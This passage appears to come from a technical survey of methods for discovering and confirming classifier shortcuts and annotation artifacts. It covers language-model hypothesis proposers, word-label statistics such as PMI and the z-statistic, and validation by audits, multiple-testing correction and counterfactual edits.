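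*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) offers a way to study how false hypotheses arise, using synthetic data. It varies the number of examples (50, 100 or 200), the number of hidden rules and the number of ways to phrase the same fact, on the assumption that small samples and varied wording make a rule harder to find. When there are two rules, a positive example may satisfy either one. Similarly, when a classifier's errors have two causes, each true hypothesis fits only some of the errors.

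### The topic instead of the difference

A proposer may also describe what the examples are about rather than how the errors differ from the correct predictions, as with B2T's keyword "bird". This mistake can remain in a system's results.

Parent and colleagues report that their system recovers the known background correlation in Waterbirds. As evidence, they note that it extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as frequent terms from the test images without using any labels. But these terms only show which backgrounds are common, not which birds appear on them. Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, so the correlation isn't present in those images. The system described the dataset accurately, but it seems to have discovered the correlation only because readers already know about it.

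### Reading or remembering

The Waterbirds benchmark dates from 2019, and chest tubes are a familiar example of a shortcut in research on medical images, so GPT-4o's training data probably included discussion of both. When GPT-4o proposes water as the shortcut for waterbirds, the hypothesis may come from the captions or from this earlier research.

*SpurLens* generates hypotheses without using any errors. Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name of an object and asked for things that commonly appear in pictures of it. They started with 32 suggestions per object and removed those that an object detector would find hard to recognise or that were part of the object. The best remaining suggestion usually corresponded to a real difference in performance. On COCO, the five models they tested recognised objects 10.5 to 20.4 points less often, on average, in images without the suggested cue. For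 LLaVA's recognition of birds, the strongest cue was a feeder.

Choosing the largest of up to 32 differences will always produce some gap, but Hosseini and colleagues report that their gaps exceeded a random baseline. Other language models, such as Gemini, proposed largely the same cues, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they used the classifier's errors. LADDER's four language models all proposed chest tubes, which could be because they all used the captions or because they were all trained on the same papers.

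LADDER's prompt leaves out dataset names and giveaway words, but a language model could probably still identify the Waterbirds dataset from a task called "bird species" and captions about bamboo forests.

Synthetic datasets are a better test of whether a model reads the examples, because it can't remember a rule that someone has just made up. GPT-4o found the cue in LADDER's coloured boxes. GPT-4's low success rate on D5's planted differences suggests that models often fail when they have to rely on reading alone, though those problems were also harder than real texts. Neither result shows whether a model relied on memory for Waterbirds, since it may have done so even if it was able to read the examples.

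Swapping the two sets of captions, so that the errors are labeled "correct" and the correct predictions "error", could show whether a proposer reads the captions or relies on memory. A proposer that reads them should reverse its answer, while one that relies on memory would name water both times. Another test would be to use a classifier repaired so that it no longer depends on the background.

A remembered hypothesis can still be true, since many classifiers do use well-known shortcuts, but it will sound just as convincing when the classifier doesn't use the shortcut.

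### How often hypotheses hold up

Few papers report what share of a language model's hypotheses pass a check. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) do so in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a much more recent proposer than most of the systems above, though they do not study classifiers. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate, and asked how its behaviour changed during training. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the games, and Claude Opus 4.5 read the summaries and wrote 14 hypotheses.

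To check a hypothesis, Yan and colleagues showed three language models one short extract from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. The models answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses passed.

Yan and colleagues also derived hypotheses from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features. Nine of the 20 hypotheses based on single features passed (45%), as did 26 of the 29 based on groups of related features (90%).

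The 21% doesn't measure how many of Claude's hypotheses were true, because each extract was only 250 tokens long and a full game runs to about 50,000. A hypothesis such as "the model proposes pacts while secretly planning to attack" describes a pattern over many turns, which an extract that short would rarely show. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the hypotheses from summaries at a disadvantage.

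Some of the 11 failures may also be hypotheses that the study hardly tested. The hypothesis about pacts improved accuracy by 26.7 points with a p-value of 0.653. On the 50 pairs of extracts that the paper describes, an improvement that large would have a p-value below 0.1, even with a single judge, so either the test used far fewer pairs or the table contains a mistake.

The more worrying result concerns people's judgment. Three experts rated the hypotheses as helpful or not and as interpretable or not, without knowing where each had come from:

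| Source of the hypotheses | Passed the check | Rated helpful | Rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 21% | 90% | 86% |
| Single features | 45% | 63% | 72% |
| Groups of features | 90% | 85% | 83% |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, although these did worst in the check. In a second study, 32 people guessed which extract came first, and only one of the summary-based hypotheses they received improved their accuracy. The check has shortcomings, but hypotheses still need testing even when experts find them clear and worth pursuing.

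Some hypotheses made people's guesses worse. One, that the model switched to foreign languages more often late in training, lowered people's accuracy by 28 points, while what appears to be the same hypothesis raised the language-model judges' accuracy by 34 points. Yan and colleagues point out that several of the pairs shown to people contained no foreign language.

A hypothesis that rarely applies is different from one that is wrong, and a single pass rate doesn't separate them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which compares the responses of two language models to the same prompts, uses two measures instead:

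frequency = pairs where the hypothesis applies / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picks the right model / pairs where it applies

The same measures would work for a classifier if each pair consisted of one error and one correct prediction. A hypothesis with an accuracy near 50% doesn't distinguish errors from correct predictions. One with an accuracy of 90% and a frequency of 2% may be true, but it can explain very few of the errors.

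### True descriptions that are not the cause

The invented branch misdescribes the data, so looking at the images is enough to refute it. Other hypotheses describe the data correctly but make false claims about the classifier. If misclassified waterbirds do stand in forests more often, checking more images will only confirm that pattern, even if the classifier doesn't rely on the background.

For example, Chen and colleagues studied programs that detect hallucinations by using a captioning model's internal signals to score each object word. Because hallucinations tend to come late in a description, a word's position alone detects them fairly well. The scores of four of the programs correlated strongly with position (at least 0.70 for LLaVA-1.5-13B), so one might naturally suppose that all four relied on position.

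To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object word, which moved the word forward but also removed what those sentences said. They then replaced the same sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removed the content but kept the word in about the same position. They compared the two changes in score to estimate how much of the drop was due to position. Position accounted for about 98% and 93% of the drop in the two programs based on attention (how strongly the model draws on other words or parts of the image), but 67% in a third program and 20% in the fourth.

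"The score rises with position" was true of all four programs, but it was an almost complete explanation for two of them and a mostly wrong one for another. When Chen and colleagues asked the captioning model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations came much earlier, and the two programs that depended most on position did little better than chance.

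## Statistical tests for annotation artifacts

Statistical tests for annotation artifacts measure how strongly each feature in a list chosen in advance, usually every word in the dataset, correlates with a label. The number of candidate features is therefore known, whereas nobody can count the possible differences a language model could choose from when it compares two sets of texts. Most of these statistical tests don't use a classifier's errors, so they address whether a feature correlates with a label, not whether a classifier relies on it.

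### Words that go with a label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in their inference datasets by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(w, l) / (p(w) · p(l)) ] = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

A word that is independent of the label scores 0. With three equally common labels and logarithms to base 2, a word that occurs with only one label gets the maximum score, 1.58, even if it occurs just once in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every word-label count. A word seen once, in a contradiction, then has 101 of its 301 counts under contradiction and scores about 0.01. A word seen 300 times, always in contradictions, has 400 of its 600 counts there and scores 1.

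Besides negation words, the words ranked as signs of contradiction in SNLI included "sleeping" and "cat". Sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and many of the photographs behind SNLI show dogs, which a hypothesis about a cat can contradict. "Animal" and "outdoors" were signs of entailment, and both appear in the example that the SNLI instructions gave to the crowd workers. However, even the five strongest contradiction words each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradictions in SNLI and 7.6% of those in MultiNLI.

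Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by how often the word and the label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

In FEVER, a dataset of claims that a classifier must check against evidence, LMI ranked "did not" as the top word pair for refuted claims, and 83% of its occurrences in the training data were in refuted claims. "To be" also made the top ten, with only 50% of its occurrences in refuted claims. It ranked ahead of "unable to", with 88%, because it is more common. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a variant of LMI and reports that "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions.

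Both measures give a ranking, but neither has a natural cut-off between real correlations and coincidences.

### Classifiers that see half the input

Contradiction is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that receives only the second sentence should do no better than guessing. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the second sentences alone:

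| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | Second sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2% | 52.3% |

A partial-input classifier like this measures the combined predictive value of the cues it can use, but it doesn't identify them. It can also succeed through world knowledge. For example, it could reject the claim "Paris is in Germany" without evidence if it had already learned some geography. On FEVER, Schuster and colleagues found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To test whether world knowledge explained this, they trained another classifier, InferSent, once with pretrained word vectors, which carry some world knowledge, and once with random ones. Accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so world knowledge probably explains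 little of the result.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which fastText got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three classifiers that received both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They conclude that such classifiers rely heavily on artifacts. The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. A classifier that repeated fastText's answers would score 0% on the hard examples, and the easy ones include real inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal".

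Removing the easy examples can replace one artifact with another. If someone deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed sentences.

Data written by language models contains similar artifacts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI's second sentences scored 72% on SNLI but 88% on sentences that GPT-4 wrote for the same task. GPT-4 seems to have followed some of the crowd workers' habits more consistently than the workers themselves did.

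A dataset can contain artifacts even if a partial-input classifier fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives an example in which the second sentence describes a boy crying. In the pairs shown, that sentence appears with both entailment and contradiction, so it reveals little about the label by itself. But the label is contradiction whenever the first sentence mentions a camera. Only a classifier that receives both sentences can use this cue.

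*SEA-NLI* (2026) presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and concludes that it is robust against simple artifacts, because two versions of the language model Gemma scored 21% to 29% without the first sentence, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. That conclusion is doubtful. The scores are F1 scores, and if they are averages over the three labels, a model that always answered "neutral" would get about 17% on balanced data. A score below 33.3% may therefore only mean that the models favoured one answer when they lacked information. And if nobody trained the models on SEA-NLI's second sentences, they could not have learned any artifacts specific to that dataset.

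### Productivity and coverage

When a task offers two candidate answers, a word can help a classifier choose between them only if it appears in just one. Niven and Kao (2019) developed measures for such tasks in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. In their task, a classifier receives a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly") and a reason ("People can choose not to use Google"), and must choose which of two assumptions connects them. In this example, the right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

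For a cue k in a dataset of n examples, the measures are:

- applicability α = the number of examples where k is in exactly one candidate
- productivity π = the share of those α examples where the candidate containing k is correct
- coverage ξ = α / n

The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64. A program that chose the candidate with "not" whenever it could, and guessed otherwise, would be right 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 57% of the time.

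BERT's best run scored 77% on the test set, about three points below untrained people. When Niven and Kao gave it the candidates without the claim or the reason, its best run still scored 71%. The word "not" can't explain much of this, because its productivity in the test set was only 0.52, so the simple program would have scored about 52% there. BERT must have used other cues, and Niven and Kao found weaker ones, including "is", "do" and "are".

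They also built a test that cancels all cues in the candidates. For every example, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. A classifier that ignores the claim will choose the same candidate both times and be right once, for an accuracy of 50%. BERT's median on this test was 50.5% and its best run scored 53.3%. These scores are better evidence of reliance on these cues than the 71%, which shows only what BERT can learn from the candidates alone.

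### The z-statistic

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the rankings with a significance test. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of those occurrences carry a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is the share expected by chance, 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. The denominator is the typical random variation in p̂, which shrinks as n grows.

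Suppose 45% of the examples containing a word have the same label, when the rate expected by chance is one third. With 400 examples, z is 0.117 / 0.0236, or about 4.95. With 40 examples, z is 1.6, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

A 6% chance is far too high when testing thousands of words. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate (here 1%) by the number of tests. z then has to exceed about 4.96, so even the word with 400 examples would narrowly miss.

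These three constructed words, in a dataset of a million word occurrences with balanced labels, show how the measures differ:

| Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI | LMI (millionths) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.58 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 90% | 1.43 | 129 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 0.26 | 1,052 | 14.1 |

Without smoothing, PMI ranks the word with three occurrences first and the common word last. The z-statistic flags the common word but not the rare one. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-statistics for the neutral label are "for" and "to", which would probably not rank near the top by PMI.

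A high z-statistic means that a correlation is probably real, but the correlation may still be weak. A word with 10,000 occurrences passes the threshold if 36% of them carry the label instead of 33%. Gardner and colleagues derive a related result from a simple model of how people write data. Suppose there are two labels, and writers discard an example with probability r if it pairs a certain word with the "wrong" label. The fraction of the word's occurrences that carry the other label is then 1 / (2 − r). If r is only 0.1, this fraction is 52.6%, and the word would pass the same threshold after about 8,900 occurrences. Larger datasets will therefore show more artifacts even if their writers are no more biased.

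Gardner and colleagues also checked whether classifiers respond to these words. They gave single words as input to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that had been trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For RoBERTa on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference was 2.2 points. The classifiers had clearly learned something about the words, but as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, they may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

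### Is every correlated word an artifact?

The z-statistic finds correlations, but a correlation must be spurious to count as a shortcut. Gardner and colleagues argue that in any task that requires understanding language, *all* correlations between single words and labels are spurious. They call such tasks competency problems and define them by the condition that p(label | word) is the same for every label.

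Their example is the word "amazing", which occurs mostly in favourable film reviews. A competent speaker knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone, because a review's meaning depends on how its words combine. On this view, the correlation between "amazing" and praise reflects how people happen to write reviews, and a classifier that uses it has learned reviewers' habits instead of language.

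The obvious objection is that "amazing" means something good. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares it with "pizza" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers like pizza, both words will correlate with praise. But replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint, so only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to disappear in new data.

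Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show how rarely a word like "delicious" could meet the competency condition. If 10% of 100 favourable reviews and 10% of 100 unfavourable ones use a negation, such as "wasn't disappointing" or "wasn't delicious", positive adjectives appear in 90 favourable reviews and 10 unfavourable ones. Reviewers would have to negate half of their adjectives to make them uninformative. Even then, changing "delicious" to "disappointing" would reverse a sentence's meaning, so a good classifier would have to respond to the word. A word can therefore correlate with the label or affect it without doing both.

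Gardner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that using "amazing" helps classify real reviews accurately, and say that it must be controlled for only if the goal is to test understanding. They also concede an exception in a footnote, for a task that involves deciding whether a phrase like "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, and they don't count this as an artifact because it is how English works.

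For anyone looking for shortcuts, Eisenstein has the better argument. The meaning of "amazing" is part of judging a review, so a classifier that uses it isn't taking a shortcut. He concludes that correlation with the label is necessary but not sufficient for a cue to be spurious, and that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations matter. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) similarly argues that removing too few correlations from a dataset leaves spurious ones behind, while removing too many discards meaningful information.

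However, his argument complicates the case of negation, the best-known artifact. Adding "not" to a sentence often changes whether it contradicts another, so the label depends on "not" just as it does on "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from those that the label partly depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Negation is of the second kind, so a classifier should use it, but not as a substitute for comparing the two sentences. Even a clear effect from a counterfactual edit to such a word must be interpreted carefully, because the edit may have changed the correct label.

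### What the error rate covers

With the Bonferroni correction, the chance that even one of the 28,000 words passes the test by coincidence is at most about 1%. Nobody can calculate such a rate for a proposer's informal search through captions or sentences. The 1% bound assumes that the occurrences of a word are independent, which they aren't if the same crowd workers wrote many of the examples. One prolific worker who liked the word "near" could push it over the threshold. The correlation would exist in the dataset but might not appear in data from other people.

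The guarantee also applies only to the features on the list. Sentence length is a useful cue in SNLI, where half of the second sentences with at least 12 words are neutral and about half of those with at most five are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues found this because they thought to measure length. They also found that 8.8% of entailed sentences use only words from the first sentence, compared with 0.2% of the others. No test of individual words would have revealed this overlap. A language model could propose such features without anyone listing them, but whether its proposals improve on a good list has to be measured.

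These numbers all describe the dataset, not a particular classifier. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) treats a partial-input classifier's success as a fact about the dataset, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that this success shows that a cue exists, not that models use it. BERT and RoBERTa relied on different cues after training on the same MultiNLI data, but the PMI and z-statistics would be identical for both.

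### Patterns in the errors

The same kind of counting can compare a classifier's errors with its correct predictions. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) introduced PREMISE, which searches for combinations of words that are more common in one group than in the other. PREMISE is the closest statistical counterpart to having a language model read the errors.

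PREMISE chooses patterns by how much they help to compress the data. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a word occurs in 100 of them. Recording which 100 takes log₂ C(1000, 100), or about 464 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 90 of the 100 are errors, recording them separately for each group takes less space:

log₂ C(500, 90) + log₂ C(500, 10) ≈ 403 bits

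The word saves 61 bits, so PREMISE would probably keep it. If the 100 questions were split evenly between the groups, the word would save less than 4 bits, which is fewer than it takes to describe the pattern. For the same reason, PREMISE tends to leave out redundant patterns, because a pattern that repeats what another has already captured saves few bits.

A pattern can combine several words and include alternatives such as "color" or "colour", which PREMISE takes from words with similar vectors. Each candidate must also pass Fisher's exact test, a significance test for small tables of counts, at p < 0.01. PREMISE doesn't correct for the number of candidates and relies on the compression score to remove false ones, so it lacks the explicit error rate of the z-statistic. On synthetic data in which Hedderich and colleagues had planted patterns, PREMISE recovered nearly all of them with few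 false ones, while most competing methods did much worse.

PREMISE found patterns in the errors of Visual7W, a system that answers multiple-choice questions about images and was right 54% of the time. The patterns included "how" with "many", and "what" with "color". These are types of question that the system often gets wrong, not shortcuts.

The patterns in the correct predictions are more revealing. The model was nearly always right on questions containing "who", "took" and a word for "photo", because the answer in the dataset is almost always "photographer". A system could learn that rule without using the image. These patterns also help with missing cues. If a classifier relies on "never" to recognise contradictions, PREMISE could report the word as more common in the contradictions that the classifier gets right.

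Hedderich and colleagues also tested a system that finds names in text. Its F1 score fell from 0.93 on the dataset it was trained for to 0.61 on another, OntoNotes. PREMISE returned 190 patterns, and several indicated that much of the problem lay in the labels and formatting rather than in a shortcut. Brackets were formatted differently, the two datasets had different rules for labelling "Wall Street", and words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" led to Bible passages that nobody had labelled. Retraining on 250 sentences chosen using the top 50 patterns raised the score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen sentences.

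PREMISE can use every error, while D5's proposer received only a small sample. But PREMISE can only describe errors using words and combinations of words, so it can't express a property like "has an informal tone". Its results are specific to one classifier. They are evidence that a pattern is more frequent among that classifier's errors, but not that the classifier relies on the pattern.

### Correlation tests on captions

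Word counts can also be applied to images through their captions. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, extract noun phrases from the captions of a whole dataset and group those with similar meanings, such as "the man" and "this gentleman". Each group becomes a feature that is either present or absent in a caption. For every pair of features, they calculate the phi coefficient:

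φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁· n₀· n·₁ n·₀)

Here n₁₁ is the number of captions with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only one. The terms under the root are the totals with and without each feature. The coefficient is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. A chi-square test checks its significance, but as with the z-statistic, the coefficient's size matters more than its significance in a large dataset. With 100,000 captions, a φ of only 0.02 gives a chi-square value of 40, far above the usual significance thresholds.

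A person then reviews the strongest pairs, because many are harmless. "Teeth" and "smile" go together for a good reason, while "cat" and "couch" are a possible shortcut. Telling the two kinds apart requires the knowledge of the task that Eisenstein considers indispensable.

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on COCO and compared their accuracy with and without the suspected cue. For kites and people, the correlation (φ) was 0.102. People appear in 92.4% of the kite photographs, and the classifier was right on 97.9% of those and 94.7% of the rest. Other gaps were larger. A television classifier averaged 89.3% accuracy over the four combinations of television and chair, each present or absent, but only 72.6% on images with a chair and no television. The correlations were computed from the data alone, so only the accuracy comparison links them to a classifier. That comparison can't separate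 the effect of the chair from that of other things in rooms with chairs, such as a dark window that resembles a screen.

The captions were an unreliable record of what was in the images. Zhang and colleagues compared them with COCO's labels for 20 features and found a correlation of 0.545 for whether a feature was present and 0.781 for the strength of the relationships between features. They take the higher second correlation as a sign that errors in individual captions matter less across a whole dataset. The confidence intervals are wide (0.153 to 0.937 and 0.417 to 1.0), so the difference between the two correlations is uncertain.

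That check used captions written by people. For some tests, Zhang and colleagues instead used captions generated by LLaVA-Next 7B, which may mention objects that are not in the image. If a model wrongly mentions ovens in its captions for photographs of pizza, the φ for pizza and oven rises even though the images have not changed. They report that the two kinds of caption gave generally consistent correlations, but a pair found only in generated captions would need to be checked against the images.

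The method also considers only pairs of features, and only features that the captions mention.

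## Confirming a hypothesis

Captions, misclassified sentences and word counts can suggest a cue, but the suggestion may be false, and checking it takes five steps. Four compare how often the classifier fails with and without the cue, so they can establish the frequency claim and weaken rival explanations. The fifth is the only direct test of whether the classifier relies on the cue. It changes the cue and records whether and how the prediction changes. Measures such as the z-statistic already cover the correlation claim.

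### Auditing the validator

Before a validator can judge the hypothesis "the classifier relies on water", it has to become a predicate that is true or false of a single image, such as "the background is water". If two people label the same 50 images and often disagree, the predicate is too vague to test.

People then label a sample of images, without knowing which ones the classifier got wrong, and compare their labels with the validator's. They need to do this separately for errors and correct predictions. In the constructed example where captions mentioned a cue in 34% of the errors and 22% of the correct predictions, an audit would reveal the false-positive rates behind the gap, 0.20 and 0.05. The true share p then follows from the observed share q:

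p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a true-positive rate of 0.90, this gives 0.14 / 0.70 = 20% for the errors and 0.17 / 0.85 = 20% for the correct predictions, so the gap disappears. But the audit has to be large enough. With 100 cue-free images from each group, the difference between the two false-positive rates is about 3.3 times its standard error. With 20 from each, it is only 1.5 times, which could easily be chance.

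Hosseini and colleagues audited the object detector that SpurLens uses to find cues. For 45 classes, people checked the ten images that the detector ranked highest for a cue and the ten it ranked lowest. They found the cue absent from about 95% of the low-ranked images, but present in only 89% of the high-ranked ones on COCO and 84% on ImageNet. For 20 pairs of object and cue, people also labelled the images by hand, and Hosseini and colleagues recalculated the accuracy gaps from those labels. The recalculated gaps had a correlation of 0.988 with the original ones. This second check is more useful because it measures how much the detector's mistakes affect the conclusion.

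### Testing on new examples

A proposer bases its hypothesis on differences in the examples it receives, so those examples will tend to support the hypothesis. The test must therefore use examples that the proposer did not receive.

Suppose a classifier gets 7 of 50 new waterbird images wrong:

| Background | Errors | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 5 | 5 |
| Water | 2 | 38 |

The error rate is 50% on land and 5% on water. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the errors were unrelated to the background. The 7 errors could fall among the 50 images in 99,884,400 ways, and 205,080 of these put at least five errors on the ten land images, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Because the test counts combinations exactly, it also works for small error sets. A low p-value supports only the claim that errors are more frequent on land.

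SpurLens shows how much reusing the same images can matter. For each object, it reports the largest of up to 32 accuracy gaps. As a baseline, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the images at random 16 times and took the largest gap, which is due only to chance. For the model Qwen2-VL on COCO, these largest gaps averaged 15.2 points with real cues and 8.7 with random rankings. On Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong context cues, they averaged 5.9 and 5.3 points.

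The cues on COCO clearly contain some real signal, but more than half of the gap could come from choosing the cue with the largest gap. The baseline may also be too low, because the largest chance gap would be about a sixth bigger if all 32 suggestions for an object passed the filters. Choosing the cue on one half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half would remove the problem.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often unconfirmed hypotheses are false, though for generative models instead of classifiers. They ran existing methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour, and between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. They propose using half of the queries to find hypotheses and the other half to test them with new outputs.

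### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

A proposer usually writes several hypotheses, and testing them all raises the chance that one passes by luck. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which D5 used, limits only the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. To keep that rate at or below α for m hypotheses, the procedure ranks them from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most (k/m) × α, where k is its rank, and accepts it and every hypothesis ranked before it.

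Here are five hypotheses tested at α = 5%:

| k | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four hypotheses and Bonferroni accepts one. The more lenient procedure makes sense if accepting a false hypothesis wastes only some effort, for instance when every accepted cue goes on to an intervention.

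The number m has to count every hypothesis tested, including any left out of the final report. If these five were the best of 20, and the other 15 had large p-values, the limits would be 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and so on, and only the hypothesis with p = 0.001 would pass. Hypotheses that a user discards before looking at the new examples don't count.

Hypotheses about the same images also tend to overlap. "Water", "ocean" and "boat" will pass or fail together, and Madras and colleagues point out that Benjamini–Hochberg lacks a guarantee for arbitrary dependence of this kind. They use a variant called eBH, which has one. It converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect:

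E = κp^(κ−1), for a constant κ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance

eBH then accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which k times the kth-largest e-value, divided by the number of hypotheses, is at least 1/α. With κ = 0.5, the p-value of 0.001 above becomes an e-value of 15.8, but it would need to reach 100 to pass alone. In its basic form, eBH accepts none of the five hypotheses, whatever the value of κ. Madras and colleagues use a somewhat less strict version. Bonferroni also holds under any dependence and accepts one of the five, so it is the simpler choice for a short list.

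In experiments, eBH reduced the false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average from the same number of queries. Some of that drop probably comes from using half of the queries for testing.

### Comparing like with like

A hypothesis can pass all of these tests when the cue has no effect on the classifier. The constructed table of 200 waterbirds had 20 errors among 40 images on land and 8 among 160 on water. Fisher's test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. But suppose someone also records whether the bird is partly hidden:

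| Bird | Errors on water | Errors on land |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden | 8 of 12 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Fully visible | 0 of 148 | 0 of 10 |

The totals are the same as before, but the background now makes no difference. The classifier fails on hidden birds, which make up three quarters of the birds on land but fewer than a tenth of those on water.

Each rival explanation needs its own comparison. To check for wrong labels, people can relabel the errors mixed with some correct predictions, without knowing which are which. To check whether the images are simply hard to classify, the user can compare images of similar size, sharpness and visibility, or run a second classifier trained on data without the correlation. If that classifier fails on the same images, the shortcut is probably not the reason. These comparisons don't prove that the original classifier relies on the shortcut, because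 the user can match images only on properties that someone recorded.

SpurLens compares images that contain a cue with images that don't, but it doesn't control for other differences between them. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. Hosseini and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies too much on the street, but a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, dustier or half behind a shelf, which could make it harder to recognise.

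Their second comparison is stronger evidence because it used only images without hydrants, so the errors can't be due to a hydrant being small or hidden. Llama-3.2 reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. Other differences between the images could still explain this, such as a red post that looks like a hydrant. The equivalent test for a bird classifier is to count how often it answers "waterbird" for landbirds on water.

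Waterbirds allows a cleaner comparison, because a pasted bird's size or pose should not depend on the background. When Hosseini and colleagues tested a Qwen model on the dataset, it identified 94.6% of the waterbirds on water and 81.4% of those on land. This gap is better evidence of reliance on a shortcut than the photographs of hydrants. Hosseini and colleagues consider Waterbirds too artificial for judging such models, but its images are equally artificial on both backgrounds.

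### Changing the cue

An intervention replaces the search for comparable images by making them. Someone changes the cue in an image, leaves the rest alone and compares the two predictions. The average paired change is

Δ = mean of [ P(label | original) − P(label | edited) ]

Fisher's test no longer applies because it assumes separate images, and here each image serves as its own control. The user can instead count the predictions that changed. Suppose an edit changes the background of 100 waterbird images from water to forest, and 12 correct predictions become wrong while 2 wrong ones become correct. If the edit had no systematic effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

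Repeating the edit with the plain grey background suggested earlier would show whether the classifier was relying on the water or on the forest.

### New images from a description

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) use newly generated images rather than edited ones. The text-to-image model Imagen generates pictures from a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and a ResNet-50 classifies them. The captioning model Flamingo describes the misclassified pictures in short sentences. To test each description, they generate new pictures from it with Imagen and measure how often the ResNet-50 fails on them. To find out which detail matters, they add the sentences to the original prompt one at a time and then try dropping the adjectives.

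| Class and added sentence | Any failure, before → after | Specific wrong label, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
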